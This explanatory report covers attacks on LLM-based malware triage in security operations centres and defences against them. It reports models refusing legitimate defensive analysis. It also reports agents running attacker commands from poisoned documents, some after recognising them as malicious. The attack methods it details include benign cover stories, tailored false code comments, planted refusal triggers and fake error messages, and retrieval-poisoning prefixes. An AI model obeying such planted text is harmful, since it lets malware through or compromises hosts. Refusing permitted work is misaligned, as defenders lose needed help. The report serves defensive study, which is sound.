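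Even when the label stayed the same, the story also reduced the models' reported confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 Pro's confidence fell by about 0.07 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 0.02. Both differences are statistically significant, but a fall of 0.02 would hardly change what a SOC does. A downgrade to suspicious matters more, because analysts who work through files in order of severity will reach that file later.

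The change also affected Microsoft's antivirus product, Windows Defender, which had detected 39 of the 50 original Windows files but missed 10 of those 39 afterwards. Defender does not interpret the story, but the added material altered file features that its detection rules rely on. A SOC that runs conventional detection before a language model should therefore not assume that the two will fail on different files.

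### The fit between the story and the file

Choi and colleagues tried three versions of the story on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model classified 14 of the 35 files as benign when the text presented the malware as an academic sample. It classified 18 as benign when the text claimed that the program belonged to an authorised penetration test, a simulated attack that an organisation orders on itself, and 29 when the text described a security product testing itself.

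The academic story gives no reason for a program to capture the screen. The penetration-test story gives permission but does not explain each feature, whereas the security-product story explains them all. The version that reached 30 also included forged file details to match the story, but these added only one benign verdict, so the explanation itself seems to account for nearly all of the effect.

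Choi and colleagues give the same reason for the weaker results on Linux. Many of the Linux samples resembled malware that takes over routers and other small devices, and a security product would not normally behave that way. This is plausible, but the two tests also used different samples, file formats and wording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how well the false explanation matched the malware's behaviour.

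An inconsistent false explanation can help the defender. In small pilot tests, contradictory details led the model to treat the file as disguised malware. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes did the same with the main false explanation. When it kept a malicious verdict, it wrote that genuine products rarely contain text defending them to reverse engineers, and compared the file's imports with what the claimed product would need. That comparison requires knowledge of real products. A small local model can store less of this knowledge and might be easier to deceive, but Choi and colleagues did not test any local models.

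### The nearest evidence on local models

Another paper titled *ALIBI*, by Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), tested false explanations on small local models. The models' task was to find security flaws in source code, not to recognise malware. Two of the four detection systems ran locally on a single graphics processor: OpenVul, a specially trained version of Qwen3-4B, and VulnLLM-R, a version of Qwen2.5-7B. The other two used OpenAI's cloud-hosted models.

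In each test, an attacking model wrote working code with a real flaw and added a comment falsely claiming that another part of the software made the code safe. The attacker could read the detector's reasoning and revise the comment. It had ten styles of comment and up to six attempts with each. Wu and Nita-Rotaru counted an attack as successful if any attempt changed the detector's verdict from vulnerable to safe.

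| Local detector | Tailored and revised comments | One fixed comment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVul (4B) | 112 of 115 (97.4%) | 12 of 114 (10.5%) |
| VulnLLM-R (7B) | 103 of 113 (91.2%) | 7 of 111 (6.3%) |

The fixed comment stated that the code was safe. The tailored comments addressed the detector's stated reason for flagging the code, much as the security-product story explained the features of the Windows malware. The gap between the two columns also reflects the number of attempts, but tailored comments changed 81.7% of OpenVul's verdicts and 62.8% of VulnLLM-R's in the first round, before any revision.

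These rates do not apply directly to malware triage, since compiled files contain no comments and an outside attacker cannot read a SOC's reports. But the attacker could test and revise a false explanation in the same way on a private copy of the SOC's open-weight model. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's results suggest that small models with specialist security training can be very vulnerable to this.

Adding more models did not necessarily help. One of the cloud systems had several instances of GPT-4o debate each suspected flaw, and the attack succeeded in all 105 cases. The instance assigned to defend the code used the false comment as an argument. ElZemity and colleagues also rely on debate in their pair of small malware models. Debate may correct mistakes that one model makes by chance, but it offers less protection when every participant has read the same false statement.

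### Sceptical prompts and independent checks

The easiest defence is to tell the model not to believe a file's claims about itself. Choi and colleagues compared two prompts on the 35 Windows files, running both at the same time on the same version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sceptical prompt warned that the attacker controls strings, section names and metadata, and told the model to verify any claims in the file about itself, but it did not mention cover stories.

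With the sceptical prompt, benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15 of 35 files, and malicious verdicts rose from 4 to 13. The starting figure is 29, not 30, because this was a separate run. No file received a benign verdict only under the sceptical prompt. The prompt is clearly worth using, but the model still judged 42.9% of the files benign just after reading a warning about them.

Warnings were less useful for the local models in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's tests. After a warning to treat all comments as untrusted, the attack success rate fell only from 97.4% to 93.9% for OpenVul, and it rose from 91.2% to 93.8% for VulnLLM-R. The models often repeated the warning in their reasoning and then accepted the comment anyway. Over repeated attempts, the attacker could find a wording that worked despite the warning.

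In another defence, the detector first analysed the code with the comments removed, then received that analysis along with the full code in a separate call. This reduced the attack's success rate to zero for VulnLLM-R but only to 49.6% for OpenVul. A SOC could try the same approach by asking the model to analyse imports and code before it sees the strings. The result is hard to predict, since the defence's effect differed so much between two small models with similar tasks.

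Wu and Nita-Rotaru got the best results when another model removed every comment that the visible code could not confirm. Fewer than 3% of the attacks on either local detector survived. However, the attacker had no chance to revise its comments against this filter, and Crawford and McClure's search found ways past their classifier once the search could use the scores. Removing strings from malware evidence also removes attackers' addresses and commands that an analyst needs.

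Choi and colleagues recommend checking the story's claims with ordinary software. Anyone can write a company's name into a string, but a valid digital signature requires the publisher's private key. A parser can verify the signature, compare the signer with the vendor named in the file, and give the model a separate field that marks the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. The parser could also compare the file's name, size and version with the vendor's known releases. The model would then not have to judge from the text whether the story is true.

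Choi and colleagues did not test these checks, because their parser does not produce the necessary fields. The checks would also have limits. Many legitimate programs have no signature, so a missing one means little if the file names no publisher, and criminals sometimes steal signing keys. Linux programs often have no signature inside the file, so a SOC would have to compare them with the records of the distribution that supplied them. Signature checks still look promising against the strongest story in the study, which presented the file as a commercial security product, because vendors of such products normally sign their files.

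### One string seen through three tools

A pipeline can also mislead a model by presenting the same correctly extracted evidence several times. Suppose an attacker plants a single string in a file, naming a password-stealing function. The string extractor lists it, the decompiler shows it in the code, and an automatic summary lists password theft as a possible capability. The model now has three records that seem to confirm one another, but all three come from the same planted string.

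Santos-Grueiro measured this false corroboration in the RARE-Bench holdout, where the two models also drafted reports and cited the records behind each claim. An ordinary program, separate from the models, then decided whether the citations supported the claim, checking the type of evidence first. A string is enough to prove that a word is in the file, but proving that the analysed program steals passwords requires suitable code that can run, or a record of the program doing it.

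This support check validated 23 of 40 false claims when it counted each record separately. Santos-Grueiro then repeated the check on the same drafts, but grouped records that came from the same place in the file and counted each group once. The check now validated none of the false claims and still validated all 40 supported ones. When Santos-Grueiro removed the information about shared origins, the decisions went back to what they had been without grouping, which confirms that the grouping caused the improvement.

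In the later tool workflow, where the records came from Ghidra, r2pipe and angr, the support check validated all 32 false claims when it counted each record separately. When it grouped records that had a common origin, it validated none of the false claims and kept all 32 supported ones. In half of the false cases, the tools' records pointed to different places in the file, so a rule that looked only for identical locations still counted them separately. To group those records, the check had to trace how each one was derived and find their common ancestor.

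When the models saw the output of only one tool at a time, no false claim passed the check, but some supported claims failed too. The check validated all 16 supported claims with Ghidra alone, but only 9 with r2pipe and 5 with angr, so these results do not show that a SOC needs only one tool. Using several tools is useful as long as the pipeline tracks where their records came from.

The false claims in these experiments attributed abilities to programs that did not have them. The results therefore show how planted text can make harmless software look dangerous, but not how it can make malware look harmless. An attacker could use such errors to waste analysts' time or point them to the wrong malware family. Repetition could presumably also make a benign cover story more convincing, but Santos-Grueiro did not test that.

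On clean programs, the check validated the false claim in 6 of 32 cases, and grouping changed none of these decisions because repetition had not caused them. Grouping also depends on the links that the pipeline records, so it may treat two strings in different parts of a file as separate sources even though the same person planted both. For claims about malware that rest on text alone, a safer rule would be to treat everything the malware author could write freely as one source.

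### What repeated evidence is worth

Repeated evidence is not always worthless. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a formula for reports whose errors are related. If there are *k* reports and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reports. Three reports with unrelated errors (*ρ* = 0) count as three, three exact copies (*ρ* = 1) count as one, and three with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5. The formula assumes normally distributed errors of equal size, which malware records will not match exactly, but the principle still applies. Three tools that copy one string add nothing to each other. A decompiled network function and a sandbox record of the connection it made are different observations, and counting them once would throw away useful evidence.

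A SOC might instead use the prompt to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four cloud-hosted models, using simulated reports for which they could calculate the correct probability. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their estimates became less accurate. GPT-6 Luna followed it closely in only 165 of 744 cases, yet its estimates improved. How closely a model follows the instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether its estimates will improve.

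The evidence on local models is more worrying, though it comes from tests on news reports rather than malware. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested two local models on claims about invented people. Both accepted far more false claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, and both ignored a note that all the reports were reprints of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take such information into account. If a local triage model behaves like the two in this test, labelling the origin of each record in the prompt will achieve little.

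Recognising a shared origin may not be enough either. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models assessing medical evidence can give too much weight to several publications from the same clinical trial, even when they can tell that the publications are related.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that two sets of records can look identical even if one has a single origin and the other has several. No model can distinguish such sets using the text alone. A false source label can make matters worse. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models weight evidence differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing authenticates the claim. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker exploited a similar weakness by inventing results from well-known analysis tools, and these were among its most effective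 comments.

These results favour Santos-Grueiro's design, in which the pipeline keeps the origin of every record in a table that the model cannot change. The model cites records by identifier, and the checking program looks up their origins. If a claim depends on an identifier that is not in the table, the program marks the claim as insufficiently supported.

### How a rejected claim can return

A correct decision by the checking program may not reach the analyst. In the three-tool test, the program checked only the claims that the models put in structured fields, not their free-text answers. After grouping, it rejected all 32 false claims, but the free-text answers still repeated every one of them.

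An analyst who reads such a report may give more weight to a fluent paragraph stating that the program steals passwords than to a status field that marks the claim as unsupported. The reply format in Choi's *MARS*, a label with a short written justification, could have the same weakness if a SOC checked only the label.

Santos-Grueiro solved this by having a separate program, instead of the model, write the final report. The program works from the claims as they stand after checking and uses only fixed forms of output. All 864 reports matched the checking program's decisions. This shows only that the reports are consistent with those decisions, which can be wrong, so the false claims about clean programs would still appear. The method also removes much of the free explanation that many SOCs want from a language model. A less strict version could keep the model's prose on a separate page,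 labelled as unchecked, but Santos-Grueiro did not test whether that would be safe.

A false claim can also return through saved notes. If the system saves a guess without recording that it is one, a later analysis may treat the note as independent confirmation. Santos-Grueiro tested one round of saving and retrieval. In 8 of 16 cases, the model asked to save an item as validated, and the checking program downgraded all eight to hypotheses. When the models reread the notes without new evidence, none tried to upgrade a hypothesis, so the test does not show whether the system would have blocked an upgrade.

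## Refusals, fake errors and files too long to read

Stopping the model from giving any verdict can be easier for an attacker than steering it to a benign one. The model may refuse to continue, stop after an apparent error or never receive the malicious part of the file. If the SOC's system fails open, meaning that it lets a file through when the analysis fails or is incomplete, the malware still gets past triage.

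A system can fail open by accident. Suppose a script sends each file to a model and raises an alert if the reply contains the word "malicious". The script would treat a refusal without that word, or an empty reply after a timeout, as a benign verdict. A stricter script would require a fixed format and record every other reply as "unknown", but this helps only if somebody checks the unknown files.

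### Text that triggers a refusal

Developers train models to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons, and cloud providers often add a separate filter that checks prompts and responses. A refusal trigger is text that an attacker plants in a malware sample to make the model or the filter stop the analysis.

In June 2026, refusal triggers appeared in Hades, a large malware campaign and a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through public collections of reusable code. JFrog (2026), which sells tools for managing software packages, dates the first Hades packages to 6 June. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counts 60 malicious releases on PyPI, the main public collection for Python. These releases steal passwords and access keys from developers' computers and the servers that build software.

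The stealer is a JavaScript file that opens with a long comment, which has no effect when the file runs. Socket found fake system instructions in the comment, along with content that AI safety policies forbid. According to SC Media, the text includes requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons. Socket believes the malware's developers wanted to confuse a model, or make it refuse, before it reached the code.

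StepSecurity (2026), which also analysed the campaign, describes the text instead as an order to ignore the code and report the package as clean. Both descriptions could be right if the comment contains both kinds of text or varied between releases. Neither company reports testing the file on a model. *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, from Tom's Hardware, mentions one trial, in which a user of the social network X asked Anthropic's cloud-hosted model Fable to scan the file and the service paused the chat. Tom's Hardware calls this trial unscientific.

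The security company ESET found a similar comment in an attack on a target in Ukraine by UAC-0099, a group it describes as Russia-aligned. The comment was in a Windows script and contained a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and takes it as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. That is possible, but adding a comment takes almost no effort, and the group may have known nothing about the target's defences. ESET gives no evidence that the target used a language model or that the comment stopped one.

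Both cases involve scripts, which the model receives as source code with the comments intact. In a compiled program, the attacker would have to store the trigger, like an injected instruction, as a string that the program uses.

### One trigger, tested on cloud and local models

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, JFrog researcher Cohen (2026) tested a refusal trigger on several models. He used a Shai-Hulud sample that opens with text resembling classified documents about weapon systems. He submitted the same file through chatbots, through APIs, inside the coding agent Claude Code, and to a local model running in Ollama.

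| Model and access | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, every form of access tested | Blocked |
| Gemini, through the API | Blocked |
| Gemini, in the chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT | Found the malware and the planted text |
| DeepSeek | Found the malware and the planted text |
| Qwen, run locally | Found the malware and the planted text |

Cohen attributes the difference to the providers' filters, not to the models' ability. In the blocked cases, he saw the model begin to describe the suspicious code before the filter deleted the partial answer and replaced it with a refusal. Gemini's results support this explanation, since the same model family succeeded in one product and failed in another.

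Local hosting is probably an advantage against this kind of attack because a local model normally runs without a provider's filter. However, the evidence is limited, as Cohen tested one file on one local model and gives neither the model versions nor the number of runs. Open-weight models also have their own refusal training, which a different trigger might activate. A SOC that installs its own safety filter in front of a local model could recreate the problem.

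Some triggers are specific to one provider. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by SentinelOne's research arm SentinelLABS, mentions that leaked Shai-Hulud code contained a special string intended to stop Claude Code from analysing it. Such a string would presumably have no effect on another developer's model.

### Thirty-eight fake system messages

The SentinelLABS report is mainly about a piece of macOS malware that uses fabricated errors instead of forbidden content. Somebody uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. It gives its operator remote control of the computer and can collect browser data and a copy of the user's stored passwords. SentinelLABS has high confidence that it belongs to a group of malware aligned with North Korea.

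The program contains 38 false system messages, totalling 3.5 KB of text. Some report expired access tokens, full disks, processes stopped for lack of memory, and operations that have failed repeatedly. Others warn of security flaws in the analysis. The text also imitates the markers that a triage system might put around a sample's contents, so a model could mistake the messages for output from that system.

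An agent like the one in Talos's setup depends on real error messages. If a tool call fails, the tool returns an error as text, and the model uses it to choose whether to retry, try something else or stop. A model that treats the planted messages as real errors may also treat its session as broken and any further results as unreliable. It could then end the analysis or submit a short report. The false messages contain no instruction to call the file benign, so a filter that looks for commands might miss them.

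SentinelLABS infers this purpose from the text. It reports no test against a model and no evidence that the messages stopped any defender's analysis. The attack could work well against local installations because they do run out of memory and cut off prompts, so an analyst might not question a report of either problem.

Ordinary software can check most claims of a system error. The program that runs the agent gets information about stopped processes, full disks and expired logins from the operating system, not from the sample. If the model's output mentions a memory failure that the program did not record, the mismatch is a reason to examine the file.

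### Filler and the memory of a local machine

ESET also describes a package on npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI, whose main file repeated a three-word phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. The package's author apparently hoped to fill the model's context window so that the script would not fit. ESET takes this account from other researchers and gives no scanner results.

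A three-word phrase with punctuation is about five tokens, so repeating it 20,000 times produces about 100,000 tokens of filler. That is enough to fill the whole context window in Talos's local setup, but it takes up only about half a megabyte on disk.

Long inputs are a bigger problem on local hardware because of the attention cache. As a language model reads, it stores a "key" and a "value", which are two lists of numbers, for every token in every one of its processing layers. It consults these lists whenever it produces a new token, so it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again. With standard attention, the size of the cache in bytes is

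2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Each layer has several key-value heads and stores one such pair for each. Each key and each value is a list of numbers, and the head dimension is the length of that list.

Mistral's published configuration for Devstral 24B, the 2025 open-weight model that Talos used, has 40 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At the usual 2 bytes per value, each token needs

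2 × 40 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 163,840 bytes

A prompt of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 16.4 GB for the cache. The model's four-bit weights need another 12 GB, for a total of 28.4 GB. Talos's graphics card had 16 GB, which is why work spilled over to the main processor in its test.

Choosing a smaller model may not shrink the cache much. Qwen3-8B, the model in Crawford and colleagues' attack, has a third of Devstral's parameters, but its cache is only 10% smaller because it has 36 layers to Devstral's 40 and the same number and size of key-value heads. Storing each value in one byte instead of two halves the cache but may reduce output quality. Many newer open-weight models also need less memory than the formula gives, because some of their layers cache only recent text or replace standard attention with a more compact method.

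On a shared server, one padded file can also delay the analysis of others. An 80 GB graphics processor has about 68 GB left after loading Devstral's four-bit weights, which is enough for roughly 40 prompts of 10,000 tokens at once but only four of 100,000. Cloud providers spread such peaks in demand over far more hardware, so a customer is more likely to notice a larger bill or a length-limit error than a delay.

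### What the server does with an overlong prompt

Inference servers differ in how they handle a prompt that exceeds the context window. vLLM, a server designed for many simultaneous users, normally rejects it with an error. Recent versions of the server in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, do the same. LM Studio lets the user choose whether to stop, discard the oldest text or cut out the middle. By default, Ollama discards earlier text and answers anyway, with a warning only in the server's log.

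Developers change the default handling of overlong prompts between server versions, so a SOC should send its own server an overlong test prompt to see whether it returns an error or silently truncates the input. An error is safer because the pipeline can detect it, whereas truncation produces an ordinary-looking answer about part of the input.

The consequences depend on which part is cut from the input. If a pipeline sends only the beginning of each file, filler at the top can keep the malicious code from reaching the model. A server that keeps only the end of the prompt might preserve the code but lose the SOC's instructions, including the required reply format and the warning not to trust the sample.

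Prompts can be truncated even without an attacker. On a graphics card with limited memory, Ollama's default context window is about 4,000 tokens, but Crawford and colleagues needed prompts of around 20,000 tokens for tiny programs. A SOC that left the default unchanged would lose most of a prompt that long.

ESET warns of related tricks, including oddly structured files that tools only partly parse. Repetitive filler is relatively easy to handle because an ordinary program can detect and shorten it before it reaches the model. Varied filler, such as thousands of plausible but useless functions, is much harder to separate from real code.

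### How often models refuse legitimate work

Models also refuse malware analysis when nobody has planted a trigger. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests for legitimate defensive work from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. It counted outright refusals, polite deflections and answers too vague to use.

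| Model | Hosting | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cloud only | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | Cloud only | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open-weight | 6.6% |

The three models refused 12.2% of requests overall, 34.3% of those for malware analysis and none of those for log analysis. The open-weight model refused about a third as often as Claude, which favours local hosting. But all three models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. The refusal rate may also differ in a triage system, which sends the same instructions with every file, because the students typed their questions to a chatbot.

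Telling the model that the work is authorised did not help. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned authorisation mostly in sensitive requests, which could explain part of this difference. But when Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests without such statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suspect that models have learned to associate the claim of authorisation with misuse, because criminals often make it. A SOC's standard prompt may well open with this claim, so it is worth testing the prompt with and without it.

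Removing individual words is less likely to solve the problem. The models refused requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other requests, but a classifier that used only such terms and claims of authorisation predicted refusals barely better than chance. It scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that used the overall meaning of the request scored 0.83.

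Evidence on newer models is sparse and mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the malicious scripts in SCRIPTIOC-BENCH but returned a label for all 75 altered malware files in Choi and colleagues' cover-story tests. One likely reason is that Choi and colleagues sent it file details and strings, not complete malicious scripts. If so, a SOC could avoid some refusals by changing what it sends. There seem to be no comparable measurements for local models released in 2026.

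### The case for a model with weakened refusals

Some developers publish modified open-weight models that rarely refuse anything, and these models appeal to SOCs. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos argues that defenders cannot have a model decline to help during an incident. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can choose models without restrictions, so refusals mainly burden defenders. An automated agent is also less able than a person to rephrase a refused question, and it may fail without anyone noticing.

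The usual objection to models trained to refuse less is that they help people do harm. This risk is smaller if the model only reads samples and returns labels to SOC staff, and larger if an intruder or a dishonest employee can send it other requests, or if it can run tools. Biasini also wants agents to have guardrails strong enough to make them refuse. A model trained to refuse less may be more likely to follow harmful instructions in a sample, though nobody seems to have measured this for malware triage. The training could also make the model less accurate, and the SOC would have to trust whoever modified it.

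Weakening a model's refusals may also bring little benefit. In Cohen's test, the local Qwen read the whole trigger file and found the malware, and Llama-3.3-70B refused relatively few of the students' requests. Weaker refusals would not help with false error messages or filler. Most SOCs should therefore start with an unmodified model and measure how often it refuses to analyse their own past samples. If it refuses often, the SOC could send only the refused files to a second model. It could consider a modified model for that role only if that model has no access to tools.

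Developers could also make refusals more precise. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of its stated purpose, which a malicious user can fake. The framework weighs how much the request would contribute to an attack and the risk of harm against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users need it. It also considers the request's technical complexity. This might reduce refusals of ordinary malware analysis, but it would not stop a refusal trigger unless the model or filter could also distinguish the analyst's request from text in the sample. Models have difficulty making this distinction, which is also why prompt injection is possible.

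### Handling a file without a verdict

Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) recommends always escalating a file that a scanner refuses to analyse, and never clearing it. Cohen and ESET give much the same advice, and it applies equally to timeouts and unreadable replies. The SOC can apply this rule without first identifying whether the cause was an attack, a cautious model or an overloaded server.

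To follow the rule, the pipeline has to detect that the analysis failed. It can reject any reply that lacks the required fields. It can also count the prompt's tokens before sending it and check that the server's actual context window can hold both the prompt and the reply. Ordinary software should make these checks, since a model that has lost part of its input may not detect the loss.

Systems such as Choi's send the model only some functions of a large program, so a rule that sent every partially read file to a person would send them most large programs. A more practical rule is to record what the model did not receive and to prevent it from clearing a file on its own if the missing part could contain malicious code. Conventional tools can examine that part first.

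Escalation also takes analysts' time, and an attacker could exploit this by sending many files that cause refusals. At 10,000 files a day, a 1% refusal rate would produce 100 extra cases, ten times the daily limit on false alarms in Canale's simulation. It therefore makes sense to send these files to automated static and dynamic analysis first, and to a person if the result is still unclear. Files with planted triggers should go to the front of the queue because, as Cohen points out, text written to manipulate an analysis tool is evidence in itself.

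Conventional analysis is a useful second step because refusal triggers and false errors do not affect most of it. Socket lists several methods that still work on Hades, including pattern-matching rules, checks for unusually random data, string extraction and rules based on behaviour. Cohen's sample also had clear warning signs visible without a language model. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe code and do not need to run, yet it started a program during installation and executed a large block of disguised code.

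These methods miss some malware too. When SentinelLABS published its report on macOS.Gaslight, the static engines on VirusTotal still did not detect the sample. Apple's built-in protection did, but only by matching the file's exact fingerprint, which any change to the file would alter. Tom's Hardware reports that the Hades malware can detect some sandboxes. A file that gets no verdict from the model and no alert from other tools may therefore still be malicious, and a SOC that cannot examine it further should keep it quarantined.

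## When the model can run analysis tools

A triage model that only reads evidence can mislead the SOC but cannot change anything on a computer. Once the model can call tools, the same planted text may lead to actions, and how serious they are depends on the tool. A disassembler mostly displays code, whereas a sandbox runs the sample, and some unpackers run part of it. A SOC might also connect the model to its store of captured malware, its alert database, or a response system that can cut a laptop off from the network or lock an employee's account.

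### The four steps of a tool call

On each pass through the loop in Talos's setup, the model proposes a tool call, the call is permitted, the tool executes it through a connector (Talos's MCP server), and the output goes back into the prompt.

Text in a sample can affect which tool the model calls and what arguments it passes, which may include a file name or web address copied from the sample. If a tool passes an argument to the operating system's command line without checking it, a malicious argument can start a second command. The tool's output also adds more of the sample's text to the prompt, which gives the attacker another chance to influence the model. A planted line that was missing from the first list of strings may appear ten calls later in a decompiled function, or in a message that the sample printed in the sandbox.

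The attacker should have no influence over which tool calls are permitted, but a simple installation may run any well-formed request without a permission step. Some clients can ask the analyst to approve each call, but there can be so many that the analyst would probably start approving them unread. When Cisco Talos had the models rename the functions in its small IcedID sample, it counted 106 tasks for Devstral and 328 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

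### The July 2025 study of 18 models

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could get an agent to install malware on its own host. The agents could use a Linux command line with an ordinary user's rights. An attack counted as successful if the malware ran and connected to the attacker's machine.

In the direct test, the attacker typed the malicious request to the agent, and 17 of 18 models ran the malware at least once. In the indirect test, the request was invisible white text in a document that the agent retrieved to answer an innocent user's question, and 15 models ran the malware. In a third test, one agent read the poisoned document and asked a second agent to run the command, which worked with all 18 models.

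Six of the models ran in Ollama, so a SOC could host them itself. The table shows which of the six ran the malware at least once.

| Local model | Direct request | Poisoned document | Request from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Devstral 24B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3 30B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, modified for tool use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | No | Yes |
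| Llama 4 16x17B | No | No | Yes |

The indirect test is closest to malware triage, since a malware author normally cannot type into the SOC's agent. Four of the six local models failed it, as did 11 of the other 12. Local models therefore did no worse than the rest, but the three small enough for modest hardware failed every test. The two local models that resisted the poisoned document are larger and belong to the same model family, so the results do not show whether size or training made the difference.

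In the direct test, four of the local models ran the malware despite identifying the request as malicious, so safety training gave less protection than one might expect. The indirect attack was also hard for the user to notice, because all 15 vulnerable models still answered the user's question correctly. An analyst could likewise get a sound report on a sample from an agent that had just run the attacker's command.

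Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts up to three times each and called a model vulnerable after a single success, so these counts are not attack success rates. If each of 18 attempts had an independent 4% chance of success, a model would be called vulnerable about half the time (1 − 0.96¹⁸ ≈ 0.52). The most effective prompt in the indirect test had a much higher success rate, 77.8%. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the system prompts contained little security advice and the agents had unrestricted use of the command line.

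Removing the general command line did not reliably prevent the attack. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three cloud-hosted models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a tool meant only for checking whether a network address responds. In the direct and indirect tests, all three put the attacker's command in the address field, and the tool ran it. The attack failed when the request came from another agent, because the second agent extracted only the address. It worked again with a file-search program that has a legitimate option for running other programs.

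All 18 models are now at least a year old. Providers have replaced most of the cloud-hosted ones, but a SOC can keep running Devstral or Qwen3 for years without the stored model becoming more resistant. The best newer evidence is Santos-Grueiro's holdout, in which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 still proposed some planted actions when the sample's text was marked as data. This shows that the problem remained in 2026, but the test counted unsafe proposals, not malware installations, so it cannot show whether models have improved since 2025. No one seems to have repeated the 2025 study on local models released this year.

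### When one agent passes work to another

Some SOC designs divide the work among several agents. One might read the file, another run tools and a third write the report. The study by Lupinacci and colleagues suggests that this can remove a protection. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 all refused a malicious command when they found it in a document, but ran it when another agent passed it on. The command worked without a persuasive message, and the receiving agent had no way to tell that it came from a hostile document.

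*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar attack on the cloud-hosted GPT-4o. The attacker sent one email containing a planted instruction. When a user later asked for a summary of emails on an ordinary subject, the system retrieved the attacker's email along with legitimate ones. In the successful attacks, the system then ran a program that sent the user's private login keys to the attacker.

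According to Santos-Grueiro's summary of these results, code execution succeeded in 2–4% of cases with a single agent and 72–80% with Magentic-One, a system in which several agents share a task. Chang and colleagues attribute the increase to retrieval, delegation between agents and each agent's partial view of the task. GPT-4o is an old model and the setting was email, so these rates are weak evidence of what a current triage system would do. The increase is still large enough to be a good reason to test the whole system, since a model that resists an attack alone may not resist it as one of several agents.

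The same work is relevant to SOCs that let an agent search old case notes. The sample under analysis always reaches the model, but text planted in an earlier case affects the model only if a later search retrieves it. Such searches usually convert the question and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and return the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. In tests on 11 document collections, searches using natural questions never retrieved ordinary malicious text.

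Chang and colleagues got planted text retrieved by adding a short prefix, sometimes only ten tokens long. They generated random prefixes, kept those that made the text most similar to an expected question, and used the patterns in the best ones to generate more. The planted text then appeared among the top five results almost every time. The search cost as little as $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding models. The attacker has to guess the question, though "has this malware family appeared before?" would be a reasonable guess in a SOC. If the SOC uses a downloadable embedding model, the attacker can run the search on a private copy.

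### What an attacker could reach

Running a command on a host inside the SOC's network is valuable to an attacker because the host may have access to systems that the malware's original victim could not reach. Laboratory tests have demonstrated some of the possible consequences, but there seems to be no public account of an attacker gaining access to a real SOC through a string planted in a sample.

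The evidence is strongest for outbound connections. In the July 2025 study, the malware connected to the attacker's machine and gave the attacker remote control of the host, including when the agent used Devstral, the model Talos used. A similar connection from an analysis machine could let the attacker explore the rest of the network.

Chang and colleagues demonstrated credential theft, though only with a cloud-hosted model and an email system. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *MalTool* that agents commonly keep passwords and access keys in an ordinary settings file on the same machine, and that any tool an agent runs inherits the agent's permission to read that file. On a triage host, the file might contain keys for the alert database or the endpoint software.

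Case files can contain victims' names, internal addresses and notes on what the SOC has discovered about an intruder. No test seems to show a malware sample leading an agent to steal such files. The nearest demonstration is Pluto Security's attack on a connector for Atlassian's software, which many organisations use for tickets and internal documents. When offered over the network, the connector accepted requests from any machine by default and required no password. Pluto Security combined two flaws to run its own code on the connector's host from another machine on the local network, without deceiving a model.

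A more speculative danger is that an agent with a command line and access to the file store might run captured malware outside the sandbox or delete a sample that investigators need. An attacker could also do harm through a response system, for example with an otherwise harmless file whose text leads the agent to disconnect an important server. The published tests include neither attack.

### Flaws in connectors and disassemblers

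An attacker may not have to influence the model's decisions if the software that carries its tool calls has a vulnerability. The most relevant published case is in r2mcp, which connects language models to radare2, a free disassembler. radareorg's *r2mcp Arbitrary Host Command Execution via Shell Escape in MCP Tools* reports that version 1.6.0 lets a request to an analysis tool run commands on the host. The severity rating is 9.8 out of 10. A SOC might connect r2mcp believing that the model could only inspect code, when it could also control the machine.

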